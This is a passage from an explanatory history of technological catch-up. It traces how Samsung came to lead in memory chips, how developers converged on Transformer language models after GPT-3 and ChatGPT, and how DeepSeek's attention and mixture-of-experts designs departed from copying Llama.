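In March 1983 Samsung announced that it would make advanced memory chips, and gave itself a year to finish its first 64K production line. Few in the Korean government expected this to work. A public research institute advised in a confidential report that a chip industry needed a country with more than 100 million people, an income of over $10,000 a head and enough domestic demand to absorb half of the output. Japan was the only country in East Asia that met these conditions.

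Samsung entered the memory chip business with technology it bought from other companies. Okuyama reports that it obtained 64K and 256K designs from the American company Micron and manufacturing technology from Sharp in Japan. According to course notes from Seoul National University, Samsung worked around the clock to build its first factory in six months, when eighteen was normal. It also set up competing development teams in California and Korea.

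The market collapsed almost immediately. According to the same notes, a chip cost $1.30 to make and sold for $1.00. Samsung still put $100 million into DRAM development during the slump, while Intel was pulling out.

Its lag shrank with each chip generation. *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*, an article in the Asia Business Daily, says the first 64K chip cut the gap with the leaders from ten years to four. The 256K figure below comes from *FAB / VOL. II*, an unsigned online history, and is less reliable. The last two rows are based on Shin.

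| Generation | Samsung's progress | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 64K | First samples in late 1983 | About 4 years behind |
| 256K | First samples in October 1984 | About 3 years behind |
| 4M | In production in 1989 | As quick as its Japanese rivals to reach full production |
| 16M | In mass production in 1991 | First in the world |

Licensed designs explain only the start of Samsung's rise. Samsung then developed two generations of chips, the 4M and the 16M, almost simultaneously, an approach Japanese firms had used a decade earlier. Keun Lee calls the Korean strategy stage-skipping because Korean firms never made the earliest chips. Shin prefers the term stage-compressing because Samsung did not skip any generation in the years when it took the lead.

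### Choosing between stack and trench

As memory cells shrank, flat capacitors became too small to hold enough charge. Engineers could build the capacitor down into the silicon, in a trench, or upward, in a stack. Samsung had to choose in 1987, during work on the 4M chip, and could not simply follow the leaders because they disagreed. Toshiba and NEC, the two largest DRAM makers, chose trenches, while Hitachi chose stacks.

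Im's *How Did Samsung Become the DRAM Champion?* explains that trenches performed better, but stacks were easier to make and to check for defects. Samsung's engineers were divided, and its chairman, Lee Kun-hee, chose the stack because it was simpler. Samsung also expected that chips with trenches would be hard to shrink further. Toshiba and NEC then ran into falling yields and had to switch from trenches to stacks partway through development. This delayed their 4M chips, and the market lead passed briefly to Hitachi and then to Samsung.

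Samsung's second gamble was to use 8-inch wafers, which only IBM had used before. A factory for 8-inch wafers normally cost 1.4 times as much as one for 6-inch wafers and was 1.8 times as productive. Because the industry was in recession, equipment makers gave Samsung discounts that lowered the cost to 1.2 times that of a 6-inch factory. On those figures, Samsung invested a third less per unit of output than it would have with 6-inch wafers.

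Linsu Kim's book on how Korean companies acquired technology, *Imitation to Innovation* (1997), is the best-known account of the change Samsung was going through. A review of the book describes the change as a transition from "learning-by-doing" to "learning-by-research". Kim observed that Korean industry developed in the reverse order from the advanced countries. It began with mature products that others had designed, and only later took on technology that was still unsettled.

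The stack decision fits this account, although Samsung did not invent the stack or choose it alone. By 1987 Samsung knew enough from developing and making chips to pick one of two unproven methods and get it to work. A company that had only bought designs would have had little basis for choosing. Luck may also have played a part, since choosing the simpler method would not always be right.

Samsung became the largest producer of DRAM in 1992 and of all memory chips in 1993. Korea as a whole passed Japan in DRAM in 1998. These were leads in production and sales, and it is harder to say who led in capability. Toshiba had a sample 16M chip in 1989, slightly before Samsung, and Toshiba's chip ran much faster. But Samsung was the first to make 16M chips in volume.

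### How the followers got ahead

In Gan's model of catching up, a follower overtakes the leader only if it advances faster through its own efforts than the leader does. In the memory industry, a company that had invented very little could do this. Because the sequence of chip generations was known, a follower could put nearly all of its effort into making the next chip well and little into deciding what to make. Licenses and purchased equipment let it start production, where it could learn how to raise yields.

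After that, Samsung had to outspend the leaders, which was easiest in a slump, when they were cutting back and equipment was cheap. From 1987 to 1992 its chip division spent about 40 percent of its revenue on plant and equipment, roughly twice the industry average. Between 1988 and 1991 it invested $396 million a year in DRAM, 2.3 times as much as Toshiba, the largest Japanese investor. Samsung then worked on two generations of chips at once, so it no longer lost time waiting for the leader. It did not face choices that nobody had yet made successfully until it had almost caught up.

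The leaders also had to leave an opening. By the late 1980s Japanese companies saw DRAM as a low-margin commodity and were investing heavily in custom chips, which looked more profitable. Once Samsung led, it kept investing in DRAM. From 1993 to 2000 it spent 4.7 times as much on DRAM investment as the average of the four main Japanese producers. It also moved early to the next wafer size again and worked on three generations of chips at once. Shin found that nobody had overtaken it in the two decades after 1993. So the method that had produced two new leaders stopped working once the leader used it too.

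Knowledge continued to leak out. In 2001 a senior Samsung engineer moved to Hynix, a struggling Korean rival, and introduced Samsung's mass-production system there. From 2004, Hynix was the second-largest DRAM maker.

### Trade, subsidies and the yen

Skeptics can point out that Japan sheltered its chipmakers while they were learning. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), in *The Worldwide Semiconductor Industry*, describe high tariffs, import quotas and what amounted to a ban on foreign investment, so American companies could only export to Japan or license their technology to Japanese firms. American producers later accused Japanese firms of selling chips below cost to drive them out of the market and then raise prices (Flamm, 1993).

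Trade policy helped Samsung by accident. In 1986 the United States and Japan signed an agreement that effectively set a minimum price for DRAM. The price of 256K chips, which would normally have kept falling, rose slightly over the next three years. Japanese companies made an estimated $3 billion to $4 billion in extra profit, and Korean companies could recover what they had spent. Samsung might not have survived without the agreement. But it also helped Samsung's Japanese, American and Taiwanese competitors, so it does not explain why Samsung took the lead.

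Governments contributed less money than their reputation suggests. METI, the successor to the ministry that sponsored the VLSI project, puts government subsidies at no more than 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the participating companies' sales. The ministry has an interest in a low figure, and the companies also sold many products other than chips, which lowers the percentage. Sigurdson estimates that in its early years the project added research funds worth a more substantial 3 to 4 percent of Japanese companies' semiconductor sales. In Korea, the government offered support only after Samsung had committed itself.

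The yen's rise also helped Korean exporters. A dollar bought 238 yen in 1985 and only 130 in 1988, according to Dataquest's *Final Market Share Estimates* (1989), so a chip that cost the same in yen cost 83 percent more in dollars. The exchange rate does not explain Japan's lead, since the Japanese share of DRAM was 80 percent in 1987, after most of the yen's rise.

### Why memory did not lead to processors

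Leading in memory also did not bring leadership in processors, the chips that run programs. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Japanese companies had 52.1 percent of the world market for all chips in 1989, and North American companies had 34.9 percent. In 1993 the United States was ahead again, by 43 percent to 40, and processors had made Intel the world's largest chipmaker.

A processor is harder to design than a memory chip, and customers cannot easily switch from one kind of processor to another. IBM had built its 1981 personal computer around Intel's design, and most software for such machines came to depend on that design. A Japanese company with better factories could sell better DRAM to the same customers, but a better processor of its own design would not have run their programs. The VLSI project had concentrated on manufacturing and neglected processors and software. Shin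 found in 2015 that Intel had never lost the lead in microprocessors, more than forty years after creating the first one.

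## From the Transformer to ChatGPT: how an industry settled on one approach

In 2017 researchers at Google invented the Transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on it, made them much larger, and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google was then following a rival whose product depended on Google's invention. Other developers settled on the same approach, and both Google and Anthropic have since overtaken OpenAI.

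### The Transformer and the first GPT models

To predict the next word, a model has to work out how the earlier words relate to one another. Neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, used to read a text word by word while keeping a running summary. This made them slow to train, and they tended to lose information about words far back. A Transformer compares all the words with one another at once. For each word, it calculates how much weight, or attention, to give each of the others, and combines them in those proportions. Most of this is matrix multiplication, which a suitable chip can split into many small calculations and run at the same time.

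The Transformer grew out of a lunchtime conversation at Google's headquarters, according to The Japan Times (2023). Eight researchers spent five months on experiments and published the results as *Attention Is All You Need*, without realizing how important the work was. Google soon used the design in BERT, which SCSP's *LLMs Tracker* (2023) dates to October 2018. BERT learned by filling in missing words, which made it good at analyzing text.

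OpenAI trained its GPT models (the letters stand for generative pre-trained Transformer) to predict the next word, which let them generate text. GPT-2, in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, in May 2020, had 175 billion. The design had changed little, but GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple programs after seeing a few examples in the user's request.

### Scaling laws

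OpenAI had a reason to expect that a larger model would be worth the money. In January 2020 its researchers published measurements of many smaller models, which showed that prediction errors fell steadily as they added parameters, data and compute. They measured the errors by the loss, a number that is lower the more probability a model gives to the words that actually come next. As long as data and compute are plentiful, the loss L falls with the number of parameters N roughly as

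L ∝ N^(−0.076).

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) cites a scaling exponent of 0.076, which means that a model with ten times as many parameters has a loss about 16 percent lower. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so its loss should have been about 30 percent lower.

These are small gains for huge increases in size, but they are predictable. A developer can train a few small models cheaply, plot their losses, and estimate how well a much larger model will predict text before paying for it. The scaling laws did not show what a model with a given loss could do, so OpenAI still had to build GPT-3 to find out whether it was useful.

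Scaling laws made the approach easy to copy because they gave followers a predictable target, as the known sequence of chip generations had done for memory-chip makers. A developer knew that the next model would be larger and roughly how much better it would be at predicting text. The developer could start without a new idea, but needed chips, a lot of text, and engineers who could keep hundreds or thousands of processors working together for weeks.

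### Who reproduced GPT-3

In 2022 Ben Cottier investigated who had managed this. His Rethink Priorities study, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, covers GPT-3 and eight similar models and draws on interviews or correspondence with about 30 experts.

DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, was the fastest to surpass GPT-3. It had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but did not announce it for another year. Google's own research teams took about 18 months, with PaLM. In 2021 several other companies announced models of similar size or larger. Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town* lists the 204-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA from Naver in South Korea, the 178-billion Jurassic-1 from AI21 in Israel, and the 530-billion Megatron-Turing NLG from Nvidia and Microsoft. The article warns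 that a larger model is not necessarily better.

None of these was meant to replicate GPT-3. The first successful attempt to do so was Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, 23 months after the original. It was about 2 percent less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had the same aim but only reached a 20-billion-parameter model, trained with about a third of GPT-3's compute.

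| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

By these figures, Meta's copy cost about an eighth as much in compute as the original, far below the 65 percent that Mansfield found for the average industrial product. But much of the saving came from waiting, because Meta used a newer Nvidia chip that could be up to six times as efficient as the one OpenAI had used. By then OpenAI could have bought the same chip. The project took Meta less than three months, and publishing took about four more, so most of the 23-month lag had passed before the work began.

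Compute was the main obstacle to reproducing GPT-3, and expertise came second. Cottier estimated that compute cost 16 times as much as salaries in a typical project. A group with $10 million to spend on compute could have reproduced the model with about four people who had two years' experience between them. With only $2 million, it would have needed the skills and hardware of one of the top three to seven laboratories. Data and published methods were much less of a problem. OpenAI's disclosure of its training settings saved an imitator perhaps 8 percent of the compute.

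The most helpful factors were publicity about what GPT-3 could do, sponsors who provided compute, and free software for training large models. The cloud company CoreWeave provided EleutherAI's computing time for free, and French research agencies contributed €3 million to BLOOM, an open model similar in size to GPT-3.

DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier concluded that they were delayed because they had not grasped how useful such a model would be, or how predictably it would improve with size. OpenAI was willing to spend more on the idea than they were, and he estimated that GPT-3 arrived about 11 months earlier than experts would have expected.

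Many of his cost estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or three, and his ranking of causes is a judgment based on a few cases. The dates are more certain, and they fit his conclusion. The laboratory that was already most focused on scale caught up in seven months, while well-funded companies that were less focused on it took much longer.

The followers also improved on what they copied. In March 2022 DeepMind published revised scaling laws, which showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Training takes roughly

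C = 6ND

calculations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words or word fragments in the training text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, needed about 3.15 × 10²³ calculations. Cottier worked out that under the new laws a model with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens would do as well with a third of that. DeepMind published the result, so OpenAI could use it too.

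### ChatGPT makes Google a follower

In the autumn of 2022 Google still looked like a leader in AI. Its PaLM model was better than GPT-3, and it had developed a conversational model, LaMDA, the year before. But it had not turned either into a product the public could freely use. OpenAI trained a successor of GPT-3 on people's ratings of its answers, gave it a simple chat window, and put it online for free as ChatGPT. ChatGPT caught Google off guard, as Fortune (2025) put it, after Google had led AI research for years.

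Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in December 2025 that the company had underinvested after the Transformer paper and had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things (Search Engine Land, *Sergey Brin*). Google's business gave it further reasons to hesitate. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, could add a chatbot to the workplace software it sold, while Google depended on advertising next to search results and had more to lose from wrong answers. Google's position resembled that of the monopolist in economic theory who hesitates to launch a product that would compete with its own.

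ChatGPT put Google behind commercially, and GPT-4 put it behind in capability in March 2023. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored 126, while the best Google model that May, PaLM 2, scored about 115, with a wide margin of error. The first Google model in the index to reach GPT-4's level was Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4.

### Why rivals converge

By then nearly every large developer was building Transformer-based language models, including the many Chinese companies that rushed to imitate ChatGPT in 2023. Several pressures led them to this approach.

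The simplest thing followers can learn from a leader is that something works, and GPT-3 showed this for very large language models. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun to scale up language models before GPT-3 but that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". Cottier's best guess was that GPT-3 sped up the work at DeepMind and Google by six months, though it could have been anywhere from one to 18 months.

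Benchmarks favor improvements to a proven method, because a new approach usually scores worse at first than an old one that thousands of people have refined. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites Koch and Peterson's argument that if researchers must beat the record to publish in the best places, they do better to stay with what already works. Several older machine learning methods faded quickly after about 2014. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks that suited deep learning (neural networks with many layers) because its scores rise reliably with scale.

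Investors have a similar reason to back the familiar approach. Scaling laws let a founder tell them roughly what another $100 million of compute will achieve, which nobody can do for an untested idea. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) reviews economic models in which firms race toward whatever pays soonest, even when a neglected alternative would be worth more in the long run. Each firm's choice makes sense, because a firm that funds the alternative bears the cost but shares the benefit with everyone else.

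People who change jobs take the approach with them, and their skills are worth most to an employer doing the same kind of work. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019. All eight people who wrote the Transformer paper eventually left Google, and in 2021 a group of OpenAI staff, including some who had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic.

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker uses that term for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than the alternatives. Most of the methods behind deep learning existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the matrix multiplication they required. In the 2000s researchers found that graphics chips, designed for video games, were good at it. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later another team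 solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Chip makers have since designed products specially for neural networks. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so they optimize it for methods they expect to last. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a new design for recognizing images, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialized chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for Transformers could likewise hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. Existing software has a similar effect. Meta, AI21 and EleutherAI all used Nvidia's free Megatron-LM code to train their large models, and a developer with a different design would have had to write more of its own code.

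In 1983, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell proposed another explanation, which can apply even if the leader's approach is not a good one. They argued that organizations unsure of what will work copy others that seem successful. Copying also protects managers, because one who fails with the usual approach has only made the same mistake as everyone else.

The reception of GPT-3 gives this idea some support. OpenAI's paper contained the evidence from the start, but the excitement came later, when people began posting examples of the model's output on Twitter. Cottier was very unsure whether the excitement changed what the leading laboratories did. This kind of imitation is hard to distinguish from a sensible response to evidence, because both lead a company to do the same thing, and in this case the approach did work.

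### Has AI research narrowed?

Klinger and colleagues looked for the effects of convergence in 1.84 million preprints posted up to August 2020. They identified the AI papers by vocabulary, used software to sort the abstracts into several hundred topics, and calculated how diverse the topics were each year. One of their measures, the Rao-Stirling index, multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results. If research is split evenly between two topics at a distance of 1, the index is 0.5. If one topic grows to 90 percent, the index falls to 0.18.

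The diversity of topics in AI research rose strongly after 2012 but stopped rising in 2017, although the number of papers kept growing fast. One measure, which ignores the number of papers on each topic, levelled off earlier and gave less consistent results. In samples of 1,000 papers from 2015 onward, papers with company authors were less diverse than the rest on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems and computing hardware, and did less on health, ethics and methods other than deep learning. But some of the institutions with the narrowest research were leading universities, including MIT and Stanford.

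That study found stagnation more than narrowing, and it ended before ChatGPT's release. Later measurements show research attention becoming more concentrated. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. It took ten characteristic keywords from each abstract and calculated their Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and close to 1 if a few account for nearly all uses. The coefficient was flat until 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. The paper also counted 918,862 switches by researchers between AI, computer systems and theory. Of these, 54 percent were into AI, compared with the third expected from an even split.

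Lu and colleagues conclude that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas that would have produced the next one. This claim is much stronger than the keyword figures support, because people with very different ideas may all write "language model" in their abstracts, and there are few years of data since 2022.

The change was abrupt at the main AI conferences. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) found that papers with a language-model keyword at five of them rose from fewer than 340 in 2022, under 4 percent of the total, to 3,720 in 2025, or 19 percent. In software engineering, *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) found that language models featured in 43 percent of the research papers at three leading conferences in 2025. But the number of papers without any AI also grew at two of the three, so language-model papers did not simply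 replace them. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that computer science papers were becoming more alike as the field gathered around deep learning, while physics and mathematics papers stayed as varied as before.

Published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do, since the leading laboratories publish less than they used to. Still, the concentration probably makes the common approach easier to follow and harder to leave. A laboratory that trains Transformers can use most of what thousands of other researchers discover, which in Gan's model means a high catch-up rate. A laboratory that tries something else can use less of their work and has to make more of its progress alone, as critics of language models who want to build alternatives have found.

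### How the lead changed hands

OpenAI had the best language model throughout 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, the leading laboratory on Epoch AI's index changed nine times.

| Date | New leader | Model | ECI | Points above the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 1.1 |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 1.2 |
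| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 2.8 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 2.0 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0.8 |

Google took about two years to recover. From PaLM 2 in May 2023 to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, its best score rose by about 16 points a year. OpenAI's rose by about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, the model that Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook. Google designed its own AI chips and had both its own research staff and DeepMind's, and Brin thought this earlier groundwork gave it an advantage. Fortune reported that OpenAI declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025.

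OpenAI later regained the lead from Anthropic and reached 169 with GPT-6 Astra. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. A week later Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

Developers with comparable compute and talent have taken the lead in an approach that another company first made work. This is good evidence against the view that copying the leader keeps a company permanently behind.

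The nine changes in the lead are weaker evidence than their number suggests, though, because most of the margins are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Only one change was clearly larger than the margin of error, and it came when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, a new approach. From the end of February 2024 to early June 2026, OpenAI led about 80 percent of the time, and no rival held the lead for more than three months.

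Google and Anthropic were also unusual followers because they already had much of the knowledge that an outsider would have had to acquire. Google had invented the Transformer, and some of Anthropic's founders had helped build GPT-3.

Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started with less of an advantage. Both bought enormous numbers of chips and hired experienced researchers. Meta's Llama 3.1 was one point below the record in July 2024, but the company's next major model, Llama 4, was more than 11 points behind the leader when it came out in April 2025. xAI's Grok 4 was within 0.6 points of the record in July 2025. In August 2026 the two companies' best models were six or seven points below the record, and neither company had ever led.

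## China's language-model rush of 2023 and DeepSeek's objection to it

In the first seven months of 2023, Chinese companies, universities and institutes released about two language models a week, many using the design of Meta's open-weight Llama. The following year Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, argued that China would always be behind if it kept following others. By then his company had redesigned two parts of the Transformer. Other developers copied those designs, and by 2026 several well-known American products ran on Chinese models.

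### The battle of the hundred models

According to Stanford HAI, Chinese developers had two shocks in the autumn of 2022. In October the American government restricted exports of the most powerful chips for training language models, and in November OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Chinese government had announced a comprehensive AI plan five years earlier, and commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened in China.

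An official institute counted at least 79 Chinese language models by May 2023, according to China Daily's *Nation sets impressive pace on AI applications* (2023). Caixin's *Year in Review* (2023) gives a consulting firm's count of about 130 by July, 64 of them launched since January. Those 64 were two thirds of the language models launched worldwide in that period. The Japan Times (2023) reported that a Tencent executive called the rush a "war of a hundred models".

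Later counts put the number of Chinese language models at more than 200 or 300, but China Media Project notes that in March 2024 government statisticians considered only about 100 substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT. The government approved the first eight for public release in August 2023, according to MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*.

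It is harder to say how many of them relied on Llama, which Meta first released in February 2023. According to slides shown to Premier Li Qiang in March 2024 and described by the South China Morning Post, most Chinese models were built on Llama and there was "a serious lack of self-sufficiency". The slides bore the logo of Zhipu AI, which had its own large model to promote. "Built on" is also ambiguous, because a company may download Llama's weights and train them further, or copy only the design and train a new model from scratch.

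The best-known case is 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. In November 2023 its Yi-34B topped a ranking of open models. ehartford, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, then pointed out that Yi had the same architecture as Llama except for the names of two tensors (blocks of parameters). 01.AI apologized, said its engineers had renamed parts of the code during experiments and forgotten to change them back, and promised to restore the usual names. TechNode (2023) reported that the company told Chinese media Yi "draws on public results at the top level of the industry". The company added in *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs* that Yi shared Llama's architecture but was not a derivative, because 01.AI had not used Llama's weights.

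A New York Times article, reprinted in The Japan Times (2024), presented 01.AI's Yi model as Meta's technology trained on new data. EleutherAI, the collective that had tried to reproduce GPT-3, published a rebuttal. Meta had not invented the features that distinguish Llama 2 from the original Transformer. Most came from Google, and a Chinese company, Zhuiyi Technology, had introduced the method Llama uses to track word order. Meta had released neither its training data nor its training code, so 01.AI had to build both itself. EleutherAI was right that copying the design gave 01.AI little it could not have found in published papers, though the standard design did let Yi's users run the model with existing software.

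### Why China was not already ahead

By one measure, Chinese AI researchers had caught up with American ones years before ChatGPT. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) drew on 712,878 AI papers from 2000 to 2019. It matched each year's all-American papers to the year in which all-Chinese papers had the most similar keywords, and counted the years between them as the lag. The lag averaged 5.6 years for 2000 to 2009, fell from five years in 2010 to one in 2015, and disappeared in 2018.

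The evidence for the last part of this trend is weaker than it looks. Because the data end in 2019, the method could not have found a lag of more than one year for American papers from 2018. The result for 2015 is more convincing, since the method could have found a lag of up to four years. Yearly data also can't distinguish a country that chooses its own topics from one that takes up every new American topic within a few months.

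Researchers can also work on the same topics without doing equally good work. China had published more AI papers a year than the United States since the mid-2010s. But American papers were among the most-cited fifth at least one and a half times as often as expected from their number, while Chinese papers had only just risen to about the expected rate. American AI start-ups also raised more money in 2020, $23.6 billion compared with $9.9 billion for Chinese ones.

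Chinese laboratories were also working on large models, and *Trends in China's LLMs* examines 26 that they released between 2020 and 2022. OpenAI differed in its readiness to spend heavily on scale and release the result, which a comparison of research topics would not show.

### Liang's argument

DeepSeek belonged to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that Liang also founded and that had bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. DeepSeek had no consumer products and was not looking for investors. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* is a translation of a long interview Liang gave in July 2024, two months after DeepSeek released its V2 model.

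Liang's interviewer described a common belief in the Chinese industry that Americans are good at making breakthroughs and the Chinese are good at turning them into products. Liang thought this was a habit China could change. He said that for thirty years Chinese companies had cared about making money and neglected innovation. They were used to waiting 18 months for better hardware and software to arrive from abroad, and they now expected better AI models to arrive the same way.

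Liang said that "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation", not the one or two years by which people often put China behind the United States. If that did not change, he thought, China would always be a follower. In his view, companies such as ByteDance and Tencent lacked confidence and did not know how to organize talented people for original work. Given their profits, he did not think money was the obstacle. He said that after ChatGPT, Chinese investors and technology companies had decided the gap was too big and turned to applications.

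He also gave a technical reason not to copy Llama. He estimated that its structure was two generations behind the best in training efficiency and running cost. The best Chinese developers needed twice as much compute as the world's leaders because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because their models learned less from the same data. Matching a leading model therefore took four times the compute.

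This estimate was rough because OpenAI kept its methods secret. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a laboratory that needs four times the compute for each result works at half the leader's speed, even with as many chips. Copying Llama could not close this gap, because Llama was also behind the frontier. To match the leader's speed with fewer chips, a company would have to become more efficient than the leader, which it cannot do by copying.

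Liang said that closed methods give only temporary protection against a disruptive technology, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. DeepSeek therefore published its methods and relied on the know-how its staff gained by doing the research. This is close to Cohen and Levinthal's view that a company learns to use outside knowledge by doing its own research.

Liang's remark about secrecy also counts against his pessimism about following. If closed methods leak, a follower can expect to get close to the leader without much originality. His argument is more convincing about what it takes to get ahead.

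### The case for following

Most Chinese companies did not need the best model in the world. A company that sold applications could expect a better base model within months, and would then have little use for one it had spent a year improving. Changing the architecture meant paying for experiments that would probably fail, and rivals could use any successful design that was published. Liang accepted that Llama's structure was reasonable for a company that wanted to launch a product quickly.

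Huang Ping, a scholar of innovation in Shenzhen, applied the same reasoning to the whole country in a September 2025 essay, which appears in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*. He argued that China should build on its strength in developing existing technologies, or "going from one to ten", as it had with high-speed rail and electric cars. In his view, China needed only rough parity with the United States, and the government would do more good by creating demand for AI applications than by spending heavily on basic research. He attributed China's weakness in original work to a culture that values useful knowledge over knowledge for its own sake.

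The economic part of this argument is stronger than the cultural part. Huang himself credited DeepSeek V2 with architectural innovation, and everyone on the team that built it came from within China. Most were recent graduates or doctoral students.

The case for following also does not justify most of the hundred models. A company that only wants to sell applications can avoid the cost of training by using someone else's weights. A company that trains its own model to a standard design pays most of a developer's costs, and the next free model may make its model worthless. 01.AI had revenue of about $14 million in 2024. That December it laid off the team that trained its base models, according to a Chinese report cited by TechNode (2025). Lee denied rumors that the company had broken up and sold its teams to Alibaba.

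### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek V2 had two unusual features that made a large model cheaper to run. The first, multi-head latent attention (MLA), reduces the memory a model needs to generate text.

For every word it has read, a Transformer calculates a key, which it uses to judge how relevant the word is, and a value, which holds the information the word contributes. To choose the next word, it calculates a query and compares it with all the earlier keys. It does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. Recalculating every key and value for each new word would be slow, so the model stores them in a cache. With n heads and d numbers in each key or value, the cache takes up

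2nd

numbers per word in each layer of the network. In a long conversation it can fill much of a chip's memory, which limits how many users the chip can serve at once.

Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, explain how MLA shrinks the cache. The model compresses its internal representation of each word into one short list of numbers, c, and stores that instead of the keys and values. A head could recover its key by multiplying c by a matrix U, but it does not need to. To compare the query q with the key, the model calculates

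q · (Uc) = (Uᵀq) · c,

so it can apply the matrix to the query once and compare the result directly with every stored c. A similar shortcut works for the values.

Llama and many other models record word order by rotating the keys and queries by an amount that depends on each word's position. This rotation comes between the query and U, so the shortcut no longer works. DeepSeek solved this by putting the position in a small extra key that all the heads share. In V2, c has 4d numbers and the extra key has d/2, so the cache needs only 4.5d numbers per word in each layer.

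With 32 heads and d = 128, the ordinary cache stores 8,192 numbers per word in each layer, and MLA stores 576, or 7 percent as many. The same memory can hold about fourteen times as much text. According to the introduction to Liang's interview, MLA uses 5 to 13 percent as much memory as the usual method. By the formula, that range corresponds to models with about 17 to 45 heads, with a larger reduction for models with more heads.

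Google had earlier reduced the cache by making heads share keys and values, which made models somewhat less accurate. DeepSeek reported that MLA did better than ordinary attention. Wang and Kantarcioglu find this surprising, because compression should lose information. They suspect the separate position key caused the improvement, but DeepSeek did not report testing this.

Liang said that MLA began as one young researcher's idea, and that a team then spent months getting it to work.

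### Many small experts

The second feature reduces the amount of calculation. After attention, an ordinary Transformer passes each word through a block that uses all of its parameters. A conventional mixture-of-experts model replaces this block with several of the same structure, called experts. A router scores how well each expert suits the word, and the model runs only the one or two with the highest scores and adds their outputs, weighted by score. The model can therefore have a huge number of parameters but use only a fraction of them for each word.

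This idea dates from the early 1990s, and Google had already used it in large language models. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) made two changes to it. The first was to split each expert into several smaller ones and run proportionally more of them. A router that picks 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. If each expert is split into four, the router picks 8 of 64 for the same amount of calculation, and has about 4.4 billion combinations. Each expert can then specialize more narrowly.

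They also set aside a few experts that process every word. These learn what all words require, such as basic grammar, so the other experts do not each have to learn it. The paper credits an earlier team with a prototype of this idea.

Without correction, a router may send nearly all its input to a few of the model's expert subnetworks, so training penalizes uneven use. A version with 16 billion parameters performed about as well as Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model while using around 40 percent as many calculations.

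DeepSeek V2 was still a Transformer, with one new component and one improved one. Liang said it was quite an ordinary innovation by American standards and had surprised people because it came from a Chinese company. V2 greatly reduced the cost of running a good model, but it did not put DeepSeek at the frontier.

### The price war

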